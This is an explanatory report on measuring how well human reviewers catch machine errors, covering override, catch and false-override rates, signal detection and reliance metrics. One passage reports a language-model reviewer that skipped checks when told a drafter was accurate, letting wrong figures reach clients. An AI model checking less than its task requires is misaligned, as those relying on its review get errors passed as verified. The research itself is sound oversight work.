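# Do human reviewers catch automated mistakes? Measuring override rates when the machine is wrong

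## What does it mean for a reviewer to override a machine's mistake?

In human review of machine recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision and a person looks at it before it takes effect. Hospitals use this arrangement with software that reads scans, courts with scores that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and software firms with programs that write code. The person is there largely to notice when the machine gets a case wrong and decide otherwise. Some laws are based on the same expectation, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether review works as a safeguard depends on how often reviewers reject the machine's wrong recommendations and how many right ones they reject along with them.

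In this report, an override is a final human decision that differs from the machine's recommendation, whatever the reviewer's motive and whether or not the decision turns out to be right. A doctor who rejects a machine's diagnosis has overridden it even if the diagnosis was correct.

### One case, from call to decision

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the workers on its child-welfare hotline a scoring program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how calls are handled. When someone calls to report possible child neglect, a worker must either "screen in" the call, which sends it for investigation, or "screen out" the call. The worker has the caller's account and the county's records on the family, which run to hundreds of data elements. The tool condenses those records into a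 score from 1 to 20 for the risk of later trouble, such as the child's removal from the home. If the score for removal reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can screen it out only with a supervisor's approval. After a call is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case.

The label is the machine's recommendation, the call and the records are the file, and screening out a labelled call is the override. Overrides are harder to define at lower scores, such as 9, because these scores don't explicitly recommend anything. Anyone counting overrides there must first decide which scores count as "investigate" and which as "leave it".

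For part of this period, a software fault fed the tool incorrect inputs. Some workers saw scores that were too high or too low, and some calls carried labels they did not qualify for. The workers could still open the underlying records, so they could have noticed the errors. But a worker might also screen out a labelled call because an investigation had just ended, or because the caller's account did not support the label. De-Arteaga and her co-authors stress that the county never expected workers to follow the score every time. An override therefore does not always mean that the worker thought the tool was wrong.

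*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A lapse at any of these steps can let a mistake through. The hotline worker may never open the records, may misread them, or may see that the score is wrong but not think it worth going to the supervisor. In all three cases, the result is an accepted recommendation.

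### The four outcomes

A machine's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses these outcomes to separate how much people rely on a machine from how good their decisions are. The names in the table come from that paper, and the letters stand for the number of cases in each cell.

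| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Correct adherence (W) | Detrimental override (X) |
| Machine wrong | Detrimental adherence (Y) | Corrective override (Z) |

Four rates follow from these cells:

- The error base rate, *e*, is the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong: (Y + Z) / (W + X + Y + Z).
- The overall override rate, *o*, is the share of all reviewed recommendations that reviewers override: (X + Z) / (W + X + Y + Z).
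- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override: Z / (Y + Z).
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override: X / (W + X).

The catch rate uses only the bottom row, and the false override rate uses only the top row. The overall override rate adds up a column, so it combines both kinds of override. It is the only one of the four measures that an organisation can compute without finding out who was right.

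A "corrective" override does not always lead to the right decision. If there are only two possible answers, such as investigate or do not investigate, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. But if there are more, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, as when a doctor rejects the machine's wrong diagnosis and makes a different wrong diagnosis. That override still counts as a catch, so the correction rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that end in the right decision, is then lower than the catch rate.

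### What counts as an override in each arrangement

Organisations set up review in different ways, and the same definition picks out rather different behaviour in each.

In some workflows, the reviewer records a provisional answer before seeing the machine's recommendation and may then revise it. Researchers like this design because it captures what the reviewer thought beforehand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used some version of it. An override still means that the final decision differs from the recommendation. A change from the provisional to the final answer is a switch, which is separate from an override and usually means that the reviewer has moved towards the machine.

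The reviewer's provisional answer splits each cell of the table in two. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation has deferred to the machine if her first answer was right, but the machine may have changed nothing if she had already given the same wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases where the first judgement already matches the advice, because the reviewer may have been following her own view.

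Experts who decide before seeing a machine's output may rarely change their answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from a diagnostic program. The eight who answered before seeing the program's output then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the program had disagreed. In nearly all their overrides, they simply kept their first answer, and probably not every one was a considered rejection of the program's advice.

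The other eleven radiologists worked in the second common arrangement, with the program's output on the screen from the start. An override is again a final answer that differs from the recommendation, but there is no earlier answer to compare it with, so a radiologist who accepts the recommendation may have deferred to the program or actually agreed with it. Seeing the output early did seem to pull people towards the program's answer. When the program flagged a finding, the early-display group reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that decided first. When the program was wrong on the findings where the researchers trusted their answer key most, the early-display group gave the right answer in 62% of cases and the decide-first group in 66%. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance, though it is in the direction we would expect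 if the early display pulled people towards the program's answer.

Every answer on the form started at "no", so a radiologist who overlooked a flagged finding and left the answer unchanged was counted as overriding the program. If the form had been pre-filled with the program's answers, the same inattention would have counted as acceptance.

In a third arrangement, the reviewer can only approve or block, like a person who must permit each command that a coding agent proposes. Blocking counts as an override, but the organisation learns only that the reviewer objected, not what she would have done instead. Whether a blocked error leads to a right decision depends on whoever handles the case next. The Allegheny supervisor also approves or blocks, but she reviews the worker's request to depart from the label. If she refuses, the call goes to investigation. No override took place, because the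 final decision matches the machine's recommendation even though the worker disagreed with it.

Drafted text doesn't fit neatly into any of this. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects a report that an AI system has written for one patient. Counting every edit as an override would include fixing a comma, while counting only outright rejections would exclude adding a missed tumour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output is often partly right, and suggest measuring how much of a draft the user changes (its edit distance) or which components she keeps. Edit distance alone can mislead, since deleting the "no" from "no haemorrhage" is a tiny edit that reverses the diagnosis. Counting by component fits the four-outcome table better, because each factual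 statement or proposed action can be treated as its own recommendation and classified by whether it was right and whether the reviewer kept it. This still requires a finished draft, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that in a long exchange with a chatbot there may be no single point at which the user accepts or rejects anything.

Partial departures from a machine's advice can be important. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) placed treatment plans on a grid of fluid volume against vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorted participants' choices into plans the AI had mentioned, plans at most one square away from those, and all others. Participants chose neighbouring plans selectively, depending on the quality of the advice, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. The strict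 definition counts these neighbouring plans as overrides, and coding them as agreement would have missed some of the most useful corrections in the data.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. The research developed around aviation and covers two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka defines an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information.

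Skitka tested both on 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives. Of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave directives that conflicted with the instruments on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the exact figures should not carry over to working pilots. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right.

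People using prescribing software have made the same two kinds of error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than a comparison group with no alert system. Some participants also acted on false alerts.

Commission errors, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation from the machine, fit in the table. Omission errors fit only if the absence of a flag counts as a recommendation. It did for the dog X-rays, where no flag meant "finding absent". When a system sends people only the cases it has flagged, reviewers never see the problems it missed, and a catch rate computed from the review queue excludes them.

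The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err stop using its advice, even when it is more accurate than they are. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the name to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. In a survey of the research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes the aversion worse, and that giving people some control over the algorithm's output eases it. They also observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where anybody will be wrong some of the time. People still neglect some good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help passed up 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out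 correct.

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept recommendations they would otherwise override, which lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion leads them to override recommendations they would otherwise accept, which raises the false override rate. The total number of overrides cannot separate these effects. Few overrides may mean that reviewers accept everything or that the machine is nearly always right, and many may mean that reviewers are stubborn or that the machine is bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an extreme case: two groups can follow the machine equally often while one corrects all its errors and the other reverses only right recommendations.

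The rates in the table don't show why reviewers accept or override recommendations. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been unable to judge the case correctly even without the machine, and one who overrides a right recommendation may have weighed it fairly and still got the case wrong. Attributing either outcome to a bias requires some evidence of what the reviewer would have decided alone.

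The same people can make both errors, rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right on three-quarters of the listings. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They also accepted most of the wrong advice. Some participants saw, next to the overall verdict, what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Their false override rate was lower than that of the other participants (25.3% against 30.2%), but so was their catch rate (35.8% against 41.9%). The extra detail made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

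## Why does the overall override rate not show whether mistakes are caught?

The overall override rate is a weighted average of the catch rate and the false override rate. When the machine is usually right, the false override rate gets nearly all the weight, so the overall rate mostly reflects how reviewers handle correct recommendations.

The weights come from simple counting. Take N reviewed cases. A share *e* of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers override a share *c* of those, which makes *c·e·N* overrides. The other *(1 − e)·N* recommendations are right and reviewers override a share *f* of them, which adds *f·(1 − e)·N*. Dividing the sum by N gives:

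*o = c·e + f·(1 − e)*

Political scientists use the same equation to study elections. They know a candidate's vote share in each district and the district's racial make-up, but not how each group voted. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this equation the accounting identity and point out that every district adds one equation and two unknowns. An organisation that knows *o* and *e* has the same problem, because *c* and *f* are both unknown.

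### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong (*e* = 4%). Each team overrides 500 (*o* = 5%).

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 400) | 320 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 9,600) | 180 | 480 |
| Total overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate | 1.9% | 5% |
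| Wrong recommendations accepted | 80 | 380 |
| Final errors, with two possible answers | 260 | 860 |

Without any review there would be 400 errors. Team A removes 320 of them and adds 180, leaving 260. Team B removes 20 and adds 480, so its review more than doubles the number of errors. Both teams have the same override rate, so that rate alone doesn't show the difference between them.

Team B's figures are what we would expect if its reviewers overrode 5% of the cases at random. Since 96% of the recommendations are right, 96% of random overrides would, on average, reject a right one. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when there are two possible answers and the machine is right more than half the time, reviewers who can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones will on average do no better than the machine alone.

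The 500 overrides could be split in many other ways. With *o* = 5% and *e* = 4%, the identity gives a catch rate of *c* = 1.25 − 24*f*, so each one-percentage-point increase in the false override rate corresponds to a 24-point drop in the catch rate. As *f* rises from about 1.04% to 5.21%, *c* falls from 100% to zero, and the final errors rise from 100 to 900.

The overall override rate can also barely change when reviewers stop catching errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers override at those rates and the machine is wrong in 4% of cases, the overall override rate is 11.4%. If they caught no errors but still rejected 10% of the correct recommendations, the rate would be 9.6%. A manager could easily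 mistake that 1.8-point drop for ordinary variation.

### What the override rate and the error rate can rule out

Although *o* and *e* don't determine the catch rate, they sometimes limit it. Reviewers can't override more wrong recommendations than they override in total, so *c·e* is at most *o*, and *c* is at most *o/e*. They also can't override more right recommendations than there are. If they override more than a share 1 − *e* of all cases, the excess must be wrong recommendations, so *c·e* is at least *o − (1 − e)*. A rate also has to lie between 0 and 1, which gives:

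*max(0, (o − (1 − e))/e) ≤ c ≤ min(1, o/e)*

These limits have been in the election literature since a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis, and *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) writes them out for voting. Each value of *c* between the limits has a matching value of *f* that satisfies the identity, so narrowing the limits requires more information. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) gives a similar result for the difference between two groups' averages.

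The upper limit is useful when overrides are rare. Suppose 10% of a machine's recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%. In 10,000 cases, that is 1,000 errors and 100 overrides. Even if every override caught an error, reviewers caught only 100 of the 1,000, so the catch rate is at most 10%. The organisation can calculate this limit without knowing which overrides were justified, but it needs an audit to estimate *e*. If the audit puts *e* between 8% and 12%, the cautious choice is 8%, which raises the limit to 12.5%.

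Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. An override rate of zero supports a slightly narrower conclusion. If the cases include errors, a reviewer who overrides nothing has corrected none of them, but she may have read every file and been persuaded by the machine's decisions, or noticed errors and let them pass. Over a few dozen cases from a very accurate machine, there may have been no errors to catch.

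When overrides outnumber errors, the upper limit on the catch rate is 100%. This is the case for Teams A and B, whose *o/e* is 1.25. Their lower limit is zero, and it would rise above zero only if they overrode more than 96% of everything they saw. Overrides also outnumbered errors in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the totals alone would have allowed any catch rate from 0 to 100%.

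An override rate at least as high as the machine's error rate (*o* ≥ *e*) is therefore a poor target for reviewers. Team B would meet it, and a team that fell short could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

### Would data from many teams help?

An organisation with twenty review sites has an override rate for each site and perhaps an error base rate for each too. It might plot the override rates (*o*) against the error base rates (*e*) and fit a line to the points. If the catch rate (*c*) and false override rate (*f*) don't vary systematically with *e*, the line's height estimates *f* at *e* = 0 and *c* at *e* = 100%.

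That assumption can fail badly. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. In North Carolina he did better in counties with larger Black populations, so someone fitting a line through the county results would infer that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black respondents who reported voting in the former Confederate states said they had voted for Wallace. The line sloped upward because white support for him was higher where more Black people lived.

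The same illusion could arise if reviewers' algorithm aversion is stronger where the machine fails more often. For example, reviewers at two sites might each catch 20% of errors. At one site, the machine is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers override 2% of its correct recommendations. At the other, it is wrong 6% of the time and they override 4% of its correct recommendations. The overall override rates are 2.36% and 4.96%. A line through those two points, extended to an error rate of 100%, gives an estimated catch rate of 66%, more than three times the true figure.

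More careful methods narrow the range without removing it. Jiang and colleagues allowed each group's behaviour to change steadily with the mix of groups, and their limits were about 45% narrower on average than Duncan and Davis's. The true value fell inside them more than 97% of the time. Those results cover only the data sets that fitted their rules, and their whole collection averaged more than 5,000 areas per data set. With only twenty review sites, the organisation would probably learn more from checking some of the overridden cases than from using these methods.

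### Does a low override rate mean a good machine or absent reviewers?

A machine can be good while nobody is really checking it, so the two explanations of a low override rate don't exclude each other. Here are three ways to get 100 overrides in 10,000 cases:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, attentive reviewers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
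| Poor machine, absent reviewers | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| Good machine, absent reviewers | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Measuring the error base rate identifies the poor machine, and the upper limit then shows that its reviewers catch at most 10% of errors. But it can't distinguish the two good machines, because *e* and *o* are both 1% in each case. A machine's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its reviewers are paying attention. With the good machine and absent reviewers, 98% of final decisions would still be right, which is one reason the problem is easy to miss. Raees and Papangelis similarly note that people in experiments can do well with an accurate system while merely complying with it.

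Calculating the catch rate also requires the override precision, *p*, which is the share of overrides made when the machine was wrong. In the table, this is 80 of the 100 overrides when reviewers are attentive and 1 of the 100 when they are absent. The number of caught errors is *p·o·N*, and dividing by the number of errors gives the catch rate, *c = p·o/e*. Team A's precision is 64%, so its catch rate is 0.64 × 5% / 4%, or 80%. Team B's precision is 4%, so its catch rate is 5%. Since there are usually few overrides, even a modest random sample of them would distinguish cases this far apart.

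A low catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers failed to check the machine's output, since they might have made the same mistakes without the machine's help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes such cases by defining reliance only where the human's and the AI's recommendations differ.

Overriding may also disadvantage the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where the organisation measures throughput. A reviewer with a quota may spot a mistake and still approve it, because rejecting it means paperwork that slows her down. Her log entry would look the same as that of a reviewer who never opened the file. To tell these cases apart, an organisation could record whether each reviewer agrees with the recommendation separately from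 what she decides, preferably where her manager can't see the answer.

### Does a falling override rate mean a better machine or growing deference?

Suppose Team A's overrides fall from 500 to 350 over a year, with the same number of cases. At least three quite different changes would fit:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Catch rate | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
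| Before | 400 | 320 | 180 | 80% | 260 |
| Better machine | 208 | 166 | 184 | 80% | 226 |
| Growing deference | 400 | 170 | 180 | 43% | 410 |
| Fewer needless overrides | 400 | 320 | 30 | 80% | 110 |

The team whose reviewers have come to defer more to the machine now ends up with more errors than it would with no review. The team with fewer needless overrides has improved the most, although its machine hasn't changed and its reviewers catch the same number of errors as before.

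Measuring *e* at both dates shows whether the machine got better. If it didn't, override precision, the share of overrides that are justified, distinguishes growing deference (49%) from fewer needless overrides (91%). Override precision alone wouldn't be enough, because it is 47% when the machine gets better, almost the same as for growing deference.

Overrides can fall even if the machine doesn't improve. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports a pilot study in which 121 people judged twelve loan applications with AI advice that was right on eight. Some participants also saw the predicted financial result of each option. They tended to follow the advice more often than the others, especially when it was wrong. The results are preliminary, but the advice was equally accurate for everyone, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

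More accurate final decisions don't show that reviewers catch mistakes either. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a machine is right 70% of the time. A new kind of explanation raises the share of its advice that people follow from 50% to 90%, and the accuracy of their decisions rises from 50% to 60%. Yet every override they still make rejects correct advice. Their accuracy rose because they overrode the machine less often, and it would have reached 70% if they had accepted all of its advice.

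A better machine can itself cause reviewers to defer to it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, argues that errors become rarer as accuracy improves, and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the machine becomes more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues add that more capable systems make mistakes that are harder to detect because the output looks more convincing.

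Reviewers' beliefs about the machine's accuracy may matter as much as its actual accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model reviewing drafted briefs. The drafter's true error rate was 30%. When the researchers told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When they told it the true rate, it checked something in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. The study used a single model with the costs of checking written into its prompt, so the numbers shouldn't carry over to people. But a human reviewer who has heard that a new version of the machine is excellent has a similar reason to check less.

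If the machine improves while reviewers check less carefully, the override rate falls for both reasons, and more errors can get through than before. Suppose Team A's machine goes from 400 errors to 200, while its reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to 30%. They now accept 140 wrong recommendations, up from 80. If their false override rate stays the same, their overrides drop from 500 to about 244. Ghanem proposes tracking the override rate, the machine's measured error rate, and the catch rate on deliberately inserted faults. For Team A, the catch rate on inserted faults should fall sharply even as the machine's error rate improves.

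## Which other figures are needed beside the catch rate?

A reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches every error. If the machine is wrong in 400 of 10,000 cases and there are only two possible answers, she corrects all 400 errors and turns the other 9,600 decisions from right to wrong. Her catch rate and her false override rate are both 100%.

Less extreme reviewers can also raise their catch rate by rejecting more of everything. A catch rate of 80% is impressive if the same reviewers override only 2% of correct recommendations. If they override 80% of those too, they do no better than if they had chosen 80% of all recommendations at random to override. The catch rate therefore means little without the false override rate.

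Two teams can be hard to compare even when both rates are known. One team might catch 80% of errors and override 1.9% of correct recommendations, while another catches 97% of errors and overrides 16% of correct recommendations. The second team may be better at spotting errors, or it may just be more willing to override.

### Skill and the threshold for overriding

Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Here the signal is an error by the machine. The theory assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides the machine when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd.

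*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the simplest version of this model for people working with automated classifiers. When that version is applied to overrides, the reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another for wrong ones. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

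The catch rate is the share of the "wrong" curve that lies above the threshold, and the false override rate is the share of the "right" curve above it. To get from these shares to a distance we need the function z. For a share *p*, z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has *p* of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Put the centre of the "right" curve at zero and the threshold at *t*. Then z(*f*) = −*t*. The "wrong" curve is centred on d′, so z(*c*) = d′ − *t*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

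*d′ = z(c) − z(f)*

Team A, with its catch rate of 80% and false override rate of 1.9%, has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.08, or about 2.9. Team B overrides 5% of both kinds, so its d′ is 0. (Textbooks often use the letter *c* for a measure of the threshold, which has nothing to do with the catch rate.)

In the next table, d′ stays at Team A's level and only the threshold changes. As before, there are 10,000 cases, 400 wrong recommendations and two possible answers.

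| Threshold (*t*) | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97% | 15.9% | 11 | 1,523 | 1,534 |
| 2.08 (Team A) | 80% | 1.9% | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| 2.50 | 66% | 0.6% | 135 | 60 | 195 |
| 3.50 | 28% | 0.02% | 288 | 2 | 290 |

The team that catches 97% of errors is no better than Team A at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. It overrides on weaker suspicion and has almost six times as many final errors. Team A could cut its own final errors from 260 to 195 by overriding less readily, although its catch rate would drop to 66%. A manager who set targets for the catch rate alone would push Team A to override more readily, which would increase its final errors.

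*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in a similar way. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, it is best not to lean towards either accepting or rejecting advice. When the AI is more accurate, accepting more of its advice improves the results.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why it helps to separate skill from the threshold for overriding. Participants who saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications had a lower catch rate and a lower false override rate than the others. But the two groups' rates give almost the same d′, 0.30 for those participants and 0.31 for the others. The extra detail seems to have raised their threshold without changing their ability to tell good advice from bad, which was poor in both groups.

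Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations of the advice. These raised people's scores, meaning the share of trials in which they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the catch rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with explanations accepted more advice overall, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, accepting more of it was enough to improve their scores. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

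The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same width (the equal-variance assumption). This assumption can fail when a machine makes both glaring and invisible errors. Suppose half the errors stand out sharply (d′ = 4) and the other half look exactly like right recommendations (d′ = 0). With her threshold at 2, a reviewer catches 50% of all errors and overrides 2.3% of right recommendations, so the formula gives a d′ of 2.0. If she lowers her threshold to 1, she catches 58% and overrides 15.9%, and the formula gives 1.2, even though her ability to spot errors hasn't changed.

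Pooling decisions from reviewers who have different thresholds also distorts d′. Even if they all have the same d′, the pooled value will be lower. z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who overrides everything, or for a small sample in which reviewers happened to catch every error. Publishing *c* and *f* along with d′ is safer, because readers can then see what went into it.

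### How many overrides were justified?

Override precision, the share of overrides that are justified, follows from the other rates:

*p = c·e / (c·e + f·(1 − e))*

Managers may find override precision, the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, the most natural figure to ask for, because it shows whether reviewers are usually right when they reject the machine. But it leaves out the errors they accepted. In a queue with 400 errors, a cautious reviewer might override only the 21 recommendations that look most clearly wrong. If 20 of those are wrong, her precision is 95% and her catch rate is 5%.

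Precision also depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* cites a well-known medical example of the same effect. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and clear 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Likewise, if reviewers catch 80% of errors and override 10% of right recommendations, only about 7% of their overrides are justified when the machine is wrong in 1% of cases. With a machine that is wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewers' precision would be 67%. Ranking reviewers by precision is therefore unfair unless they handle similar cases from the same machine.

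### Catching an error without correcting it

With more than two possible answers, the correction rate can fall well below the catch rate. If reviewers override 200 of 400 wrong diagnoses, replacing 120 with the right diagnosis and 80 with another wrong one, the catch rate is 50% and the correction rate is 30%. More options can widen the gap. On a question with five options, a reviewer who rejects the machine's wrong answer and guesses among the other four will be right only a quarter of the time.

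The choice between the two rates depends on what happens after the override. If the reviewer's own answer takes effect, the correction rate shows how many errors the review removed. If an override sends the case to a specialist, the catch rate may be more useful, since the reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong.

The correction rate treats all wrong answers as equally bad. So does *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested people's use of advice from a language model on questions from the US law-school admission test. That is reasonable for an exam, but in medicine, sending a dengue patient home with a diagnosis of a cold is likely to do more harm than mistaking a cold for influenza.

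### Missing skill or deference?

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that accepting a wrong recommendation because you lack the skill to judge the case is very different, especially ethically, from deferring to the machine. To tell the two apart, they have people answer before and after seeing the advice and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree.

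The method yields two measures:

- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which she kept her right answer.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.

As formulas, with each term standing for a number of cases:

*Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers given up)*

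*Relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected / (wrong answers corrected + wrong answers kept)*

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies the same definitions case by case. The person's first answer and the advice determine whether a case counts in the denominator, regardless of the final decision.

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the machine makes 400 errors. The reviewers first answer alone and are right in 250 of those cases. After seeing the machine's answer, they keep 150 of their right answers and abandon 100, so their relative self-reliance is 150/250, or 60%. In the other 150 cases, their first answer is wrong and therefore matches the machine's, so we assume they leave it unchanged. They therefore catch 150 of the 400 errors, a catch rate of 37.5%. Of the 250 misses, 150 reflect missing skill and 100 reflect deference.

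Another team could have the same catch rate for different reasons. If its reviewers would get only 160 of the 400 cases right on their own, and keep 150 of those answers after seeing the recommendation, their relative self-reliance is 94%. Only ten of their misses come from deferring to the machine. This team probably needs better training or more information about each case, while the first team might benefit more from changing how and when reviewers see the recommendation.

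The split between skill and deference is imperfect, because people are sometimes right by luck. The first team's reviewers might know the answer in 100 of the 400 cases and guess in the other 300. About half of those guesses would be right, giving the same total of 250 right answers. All 100 of the right answers they gave up could then have been lucky guesses. Dropping a guess in favour of a machine that is right 96% of the time is sensible, even though it counts as deference when the machine is wrong. Asking reviewers how confident they were in their first answers would help to identify these cases.

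Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the machine is right. Suppose the first team's reviewers would get 1,200 of the other 9,600 cases wrong on their own, and they switch to the machine's answer in 900 of those 1,200. Their relative AI reliance is 75%. In the remaining 300 cases, they override a correct recommendation.

People can rely too little on a system because they overestimate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and advice from an AI system, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the system less. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But participants who had underestimated themselves then used the advice less well than before, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the system. Training meant to reduce one kind of mistake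 can evidently cause the other, so both are worth measuring before and after training.

### The dominance view

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) starts from the influence a system has on people's decisions, which it calls technological dominance. This influence has a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, algorithm appreciation. The paper illustrates its methods with four medical case studies.

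The table shows how their terms match those of Schemmer and colleagues, with the numbers from the example above.

| First answer | Machine | Final answer | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 100 |
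| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 900 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 300 |

Cabitza and colleagues also name the four patterns that Schemmer and colleagues leave out, in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong.

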